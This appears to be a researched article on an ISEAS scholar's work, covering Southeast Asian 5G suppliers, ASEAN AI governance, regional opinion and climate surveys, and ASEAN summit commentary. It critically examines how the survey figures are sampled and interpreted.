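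Chinese suppliers have kept a strong position since. Wang Zheng found in a paper for ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute that Chinese technology companies made decent progress with 5G investments in Southeast Asia between 2020 and 2023. *What's Next for 5G in Southeast Asia?* (Harjani and Priyandita, 2023) describes the approach of Southeast Asian countries as nuanced and measured, given their development needs. Malaysia chose Ericsson in 2021 to build its first national 5G network, but U Mobile, which is building the second, has turned to Huawei and ZTE. Even Vietnam has since bought some Chinese 5G equipment. Countries have diversified much as Martinus hoped, but mainly through separate national and commercial decisions.

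### How much she has written about AI

In the 2022 chapter, Martinus lists AI with big data and connected sensors among the tools smart cities use to reduce traffic or air pollution, and mentions it as a feature of a planned business district in Manila Bay. She comes closest to discussing AI's risks in her account of the Philippine camera project, since facial recognition is a form of AI. However, she analyses the project as a matter of surveillance and suppliers, and does not propose rules for AI.

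Kristina Fong, an economist and colleague of Martinus at the ASEAN Studies Centre, has done most of the centre's work on AI governance. Fong's *From Paper to Practice* (2024) examines the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the region's digital ministers endorsed in February 2024. The guide is voluntary and is meant for organisations that develop or use AI for commercial, non-military purposes. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and security, and encourages designers to let people take over when an AI system causes harm.

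Fong thinks a light approach suits ASEAN because it has no central legislature and its members differ widely in their ability to regulate. At the time, Brunei and Laos had no AI governance policy, while Thailand was attempting mandatory standards. But she warns that voluntary rules may not work, and that following them would cost the smallest companies the most per employee. NYSEAN's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?* summarises a 2026 paper in which she returned to the subject. These arguments are Fong's, and working at the same centre is not evidence that Martinus shares them.

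ASEAN published an expanded AI guide in 2025 and established an AI Safety Network, whose secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The network featured at an event in Kuala Lumpur on 28 October 2025, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia and WEF Drive ASEAN's Next Leap in AI Governance* (2025).

Two days later, *47th ASEAN Summit* (Lin, Martinus and Fong, 2025) listed seven takeaways from that week's ASEAN summit in the same city. AI was not among them, and the digital economy appeared only as a topic in two trade agreements. *ASEAN's Collective Resilience Agenda* (Lin, Fong and Martinus, 2026), a commentary on the next summit, mentions data cables and maritime cybersecurity but not AI. None of the eight highlights in *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026), the centre's annual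 opinion survey, is about AI either. All three are joint works about regional affairs in general, so the omission is weak evidence of how important Martinus herself considers AI.

Searches found no article by Martinus devoted to AI governance. None of the six pieces in her South China Morning Post feed is about AI, nor is any of the five most recent articles on her Fulcrum author page as of June 2026. She has written dozens of other articles for Fulcrum, so she may have discussed AI governance briefly in one of them.

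## Regional surveys, ASEAN politics and climate policy

Much of the evidence in Martinus's recent commentary comes from two surveys she co-edits. The State of Southeast Asia Survey covers the views of people in policy, business and research on regional affairs, and the Southeast Asia Climate Outlook covers a broader group's views on climate change. She interprets the results in short articles.

### Who answers the State of Southeast Asia Survey

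The survey began in 2019. For the 2026 edition, Lin and colleagues collected 2,008 online responses in seven languages between 5 January and 20 February. Respondents had to be nationals of an ASEAN member state and meet criteria for age, education and type of employer. The researchers also screened them for knowledge of ASEAN and interest in current affairs.

The survey used purposive sampling, in which researchers choose people who fit a description instead of drawing names at random. Some respondents came from panel providers, companies that keep lists of people willing to answer surveys. The team removed duplicate responses and those from people who rushed or ticked the same option throughout.

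The respondents are better described as educated professionals who follow the news than as "elites", the term commentators usually use. About 90% have a degree, but the largest group, 42.9%, works in the private sector, and only 21.1% work for a government. Lin and colleagues describe the survey as a snapshot of people able to inform or influence policy, not a definitive view of the region.

Each country counts equally in the regional average because each has an equal say in ASEAN, so Brunei has the same weight as Indonesia. The 2026 average includes Timor-Leste for the first time. Only about 67 people responded there, compared with 246 in Singapore, so each Timorese response has nearly four times the weight of a Singaporean one. Lin and colleagues advise reading the averages alongside the country results.

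### What respondents think of ASEAN

In 2026, 34.7% of respondents said their top concern about ASEAN was that it is slow and ineffective, almost the same share as in 2025. Another 32.2% were most concerned that it was becoming an arena for competition between major powers. The 2025 average covered ten countries and the 2026 average covers eleven, which may explain part of the apparent increase in this second share. The last column below averages the country results for the original ten.

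| Top concern about ASEAN | 2025, ten countries | 2026, eleven countries | 2026, same ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and ineffective | 35.0% | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| Arena for major powers | 29.8% | 32.2% | 29.9% |
| Unable to respond to internal crises | 12.2% | 18.1% | 17.2% |
| Increasingly disunited | 13.3% | 10.6% | 11.4% |
| Elitist and disconnected | 9.6% | 4.3% | 4.8% |

On a like-for-like basis, worry about major powers did not grow, while the share of respondents calling ASEAN slow rose slightly. The main change was greater concern about internal crises, which is unsurprising after a year of fighting between Cambodia and Thailand.

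In Fulcrum's *ASEAN in 2026*, Martinus and Indira Zahra Aridati conclude that ASEAN "remains indispensable, but increasingly insufficient". They write that a majority finds it slow and that a majority agrees it took active steps to mediate the border conflict, but neither share exceeds half, and the second is 38.9%. The finding about slowness comes from a question that offered only criticisms, so it can rank complaints but can't show how many people are satisfied.

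Answers to the border question support their conclusion more strongly than they suggest. In addition to the 38.9%, 28.1% said ASEAN was doing its best within its institutional limits, so two-thirds gave an answer that was favourable or at least forgiving. Cambodian and Thai respondents were about as likely as others to credit ASEAN with active steps.

Their claim that most of the region welcomes ASEAN's growing influence is less well supported. They report that 68.1% welcome its political and strategic influence, but only 15.3% consider it the most influential political and strategic power. According to Asia Times, the 2022 edition's figures for worry about China covered only respondents who had named China as the leading power. If the 2026 question worked the same way, the 68.1% covers only the 15.3% who named ASEAN, so about one in ten of all respondents said they welcomed its influence.

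### The United States or China

The survey's best-known question asks whether ASEAN should align with the United States or China if it had to choose. In 2026, 52.0% chose China and 48.0% the United States. The answer changes often. China had 43% in 2022, and the United States led by 22 points in 2023. China led narrowly in 2024 with 50.5%, and the United States regained the lead in 2025.

*The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026), a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the latest result as part of a shift towards Beijing. It adds that more than half of respondents call US leadership their biggest geopolitical concern. That figure, 51.9%, comes from a question that asked respondents what worried their *government* and let them choose three concerns, so it is weaker evidence of their own feelings.

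In *Southeast Asia: Not Choosing Sides but Options*, published on Fulcrum, Lin and Martinus (2026) read the same survey differently. They argue that the region is uneasy about both the United States and China and wants to keep its options open. More respondents worry about each power's influence than welcome it, and the United States has fallen to fourth place as a leader on free trade, behind ASEAN, China and the European Union. Respondents who want to hedge against the rivalry prefer the EU and Japan as partners. Lin and Martinus expect more cooperation in small coalitions with "middle powers", countries such as Japan and Australia that have influence but are not superpowers.

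An even split could mean that half the respondents are firmly on each side, so it does not by itself show that people want to avoid choosing. Lin and Martinus have better evidence in a different question, where 55.2% said ASEAN should deal with pressure from the two powers by strengthening its own resilience and unity. Respondents may prefer this policy, but governments may still move closer to one side when they need investment or military help.

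### Elites and the public in Singapore and Indonesia

In *Elites vs citizens*, Martinus (2023) examined how far such respondents differ from the public by comparing ISEAS results on China with public polls in two countries. In Singapore, the ISEAS respondents had little trust in China's leadership, while a 2021 Pew Research Center poll found that citizens viewed China favourably. In Indonesia, the ISEAS respondents had become more positive about China over three years, while Lowy Institute polls found the public warier of China's influence than a decade earlier.

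She gives two general explanations on Fulcrum. Elites think about long-term national interests, while many citizens put immediate economic and social issues first. Elites also have better information, while the public depends on the media and word of mouth. She adds local reasons. Singapore trades heavily with China, and most of its citizens are ethnic Chinese. Indonesian elites value Chinese money and want good relations to help settle the dispute over the Natuna Islands, while ordinary Indonesians worry about Chinese mining companies and workers taking local jobs.

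The local reasons are more convincing than the general ones. Immediate economic concerns supposedly make Singaporeans warmer to China and Indonesians cooler, so the general rule cannot predict either result. The point about information is also doubtful for current survey respondents, 84.5% of whom named social media among their top three news sources in 2026.

Martinus warns that the surveys differ in purpose, sampling and timing. They also measured different attitudes, since a person can like China and still not trust it to lead. In a 2022 poll, researchers at Palacký University Olomouc in the Czech Republic found that more than 80% of ordinary Indonesians felt positive about China, which complicates the Indonesian half of her argument. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Lowy polls, because people may like a country and still fear its influence, but it makes "wary" an incomplete description.

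The best comparison comes from a question that the Czech researchers and ISEAS both asked about which power to align with. In Singapore, about a third of the public chose China, compared with a fifth of ISEAS respondents. In Indonesia, about 35% of the public chose China, compared with 44% of ISEAS respondents. Both differences are in the direction Martinus described. The two groups differed by only a few points in Malaysia and the Philippines, but in Vietnam 10% of the public chose China, compared with 26% of ISEAS respondents. The ISEAS survey is therefore a poor substitute for a public poll, and no single correction would fix it because the direction of the gap varies by country.

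### The Southeast Asia Climate Outlook

The Climate Outlook is a survey meant to reach ordinary people. Martinus presented its first results at an ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute webinar in December 2020. The latest edition, launched on 1 October 2026, has 3,706 respondents from all 11 ASEAN countries. Of these, 44.6% named rising energy prices and living costs as their main worry about moving away from fossil fuels, down from 52.4% in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Energy prices, cost of living top ASEAN energy transition concerns* (2026). Concern about energy shortages rose from 20.3% to 26.1%.

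CNA's *Climate fears rank behind economic survival in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes climate change as a lower priority than economic survival for ordinary citizens. In the State of Southeast Asia Survey the same year, 60.0% of respondents named climate change among the region's three main challenges, more than named any other problem. The professionals surveyed may worry more about the climate than the public does, but the questions also differ, and it is easier to rank climate change first among a region's problems than among those of one's own household.

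The 2024 edition has fuller published results on governments and activism. Seah, Martinus and colleagues (2024), in *Southeast Asia Climate Outlook*, surveyed 2,931 people aged 16 or over in six languages. They included students, retired people and the unemployed, and weighted the regional results by gender and population instead of counting each country equally. Indonesia has about two-fifths of the region's people, so the regional figures depend heavily on some 360 Indonesian respondents. About 62% of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree and only 7.7% lived in rural areas, and the weighting corrects for neither. The sample is closer to the general public than the other survey's, but it underrepresents farmers, who are among the people most exposed to drought.

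Only 22.1% of respondents said their government treated climate change as an urgent priority and spent enough on it, ranging from 9.6% in Myanmar to 50.1% in Singapore. Another 36.2% said their government knew about the threat but did not spend enough, and 23.9% said it paid too little attention. The 22.1% was up from 8.2%, a figure that Seah and colleagues date to 2021 in their chart and to 2023 in their text, so it is unclear how quickly opinion improved. Martinus and her co-authors had already reported in Fulcrum's *Southeast Asians Weigh In On Climate Issues* (2021) that people wanted their governments to do more.

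Far fewer respondents took political action than changed their habits. In 2024, 71.4% said they had cut down on single-use plastics in the past year, while 18.8% had joined climate groups or attended seminars, 15.5% had signed petitions, 6.3% had contacted political representatives and 5.8% had gone to protests. Respondents could choose several answers, so these groups overlap.

Martinus summed up an earlier edition's results in the title of a Fulcrum commentary, "Lagging Leadership, Passive People". "Passive" is a little harsh, since many Southeast Asians live under governments that punish protest. Yet the highest protest figures in 2024 were from Cambodia (13.8%) and Vietnam (13.3%), where the authorities restrict demonstrations, while Indonesia had 3.1% and the Philippines 3.5%. Some respondents may have counted official campaigns or awareness events as protests, so the regional figure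 of 5.8% may be too high.

In November 2025, Martinus and Samuel Chng, an urban psychology researcher at the Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities (LKYCIC), presented a study of all the editions from 2020 to 2024. LKYCIC produced the study with ISEAS. According to LKYCIC, the study identified six trends, including the gap between lifestyle changes and political action, and a growing reluctance to phase out coal immediately because of concerns about energy security and the cost of living. About two-thirds of the study's 7,654 responses came from the last two editions, so it has much less evidence for the early years, particularly for individual countries.

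### Climate policy

Martinus's publications on climate governance, now one of her main interests, deal with cities, world trade rules and ASEAN.

She edited the book *Cities and Climate Challenges in Southeast Asia* with Qiu Jiahui and Seah. The subject connects her planning background to her climate work, and there is public demand for cities to do more. In the 2024 Climate Outlook, 52.7% of respondents put subnational governments, such as those of cities and provinces, among the three groups most responsible for tackling climate change, but only 9.9% thought they had been the most active. The gap is partly because the second question allowed only one answer, though 27.8% chose national governments on that question. As with smart cities, local governments often lack the money and powers to do what people expect of them.

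After COP28, the UN climate conference in Dubai in late 2023, Martinus wrote a commentary for Fulcrum on carbon border charges, which make importers pay for the greenhouse gases released in making goods such as steel or cement. Without these charges, factories could avoid a carbon price at home by moving abroad. The European Union's version subtracts any carbon price already paid where the goods were made. Martinus argued that the furore over the conference had led people to overlook the World Trade Organization's emphasis on the link between trade and climate change.

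A government that taxes carbon itself can keep money that its exporters would otherwise pay to Europe, which matters in Southeast Asia because its economies depend on exports. A carbon tax may also be less unpopular than politicians fear, since 70.4% of respondents to the 2024 Climate Outlook supported a national one. But it is easier to support a tax in a survey than to accept a higher electricity bill, and only 36.7% of those supporters were greatly willing to bear the cost personally, while 56.3% were moderately willing.

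Seah, Martinus and Qiu wrote the more recent "ASEAN's Evolving Climate Governance Framework". They argue on Fulcrum that ASEAN's climate institutions have developed in response to the need to align regional ambition with the 2015 Paris Agreement on limiting global warming. They consider regional coordination vital for speeding up the green transition and attracting foreign climate finance.

The case for finance is easier to make than the case for emissions targets. Investors in a power line between two countries, for example, need both governments to agree on rules. But each country sets its own emissions target under the Paris Agreement, and ASEAN can't make a member aim higher. By May 2026, Lin and Martinus were also recommending smaller groups for this work, such as the Asia Zero Emission Community, in which ASEAN countries cooperate with Japan and Australia. They presented these groups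 as a complement to ASEAN, but the recommendation implies that waiting for the whole organisation takes too long.

### ASEAN's summits and its limits

Martinus's commentaries on ASEAN have become less hopeful, though not steadily. In November 2022 she wrote *Asean's 'summit season' was a smooth ride despite year of turbulence* with Seah and Lin. Writing alone about the 2024 survey, she judged ASEAN's record mixed but thought it was making progress. In October 2025 she, Lin and Kristina Fong assessed Malaysia's year as chair in a commentary with "Steadiness Amid Shifting Tides" in its title.

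The 2026 survey article by Martinus and Aridati is more critical. They credit ASEAN with achievements in 2025, including the admission of Timor-Leste, an upgraded trade agreement with China and substantial agreement on a digital economy pact. But they argue that consensus decisions, the principle of not interfering in members' affairs and reliance on a chair that changes every year keep ASEAN's responses small. Their example is Myanmar, where 40.4% of respondents favoured talking to all sides, the most popular option, while 18.5% wanted to limit contact with the regime and 15.8% wanted harder measures such as sanctions.

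They want ASEAN to become more responsive and cohesive, with a clearer strategy. They welcome the ASEAN Geoeconomics Task Force, which governments set up in 2025 to coordinate their response to American tariffs, but say concrete action needs to follow. The survey's answers on economic integration suggest a more basic obstacle. Respondents blamed member states' limited capacity to implement agreements (30.2%) and their unequal development (30.1%) far more often than a lack of political will (12.1%). Even a better-organised ASEAN would depend on national ministries that may lack the staff or money to carry out its decisions.

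Lin, Fong and Martinus returned to the problem on Fulcrum after the next summit, in "ASEAN's Collective Resilience Agenda: Can It Deliver Under Pressure?" They argue that crises are increasingly connected, and that ASEAN has to strengthen energy security, maritime cooperation and crisis coordination before the next one. Maritime cooperation may be the hardest of these to achieve. In the 2026 survey, 87.7% of Filipino respondents put aggressive behaviour in the South China Sea among their government's top three concerns, compared with 15.8% of Thai respondents.
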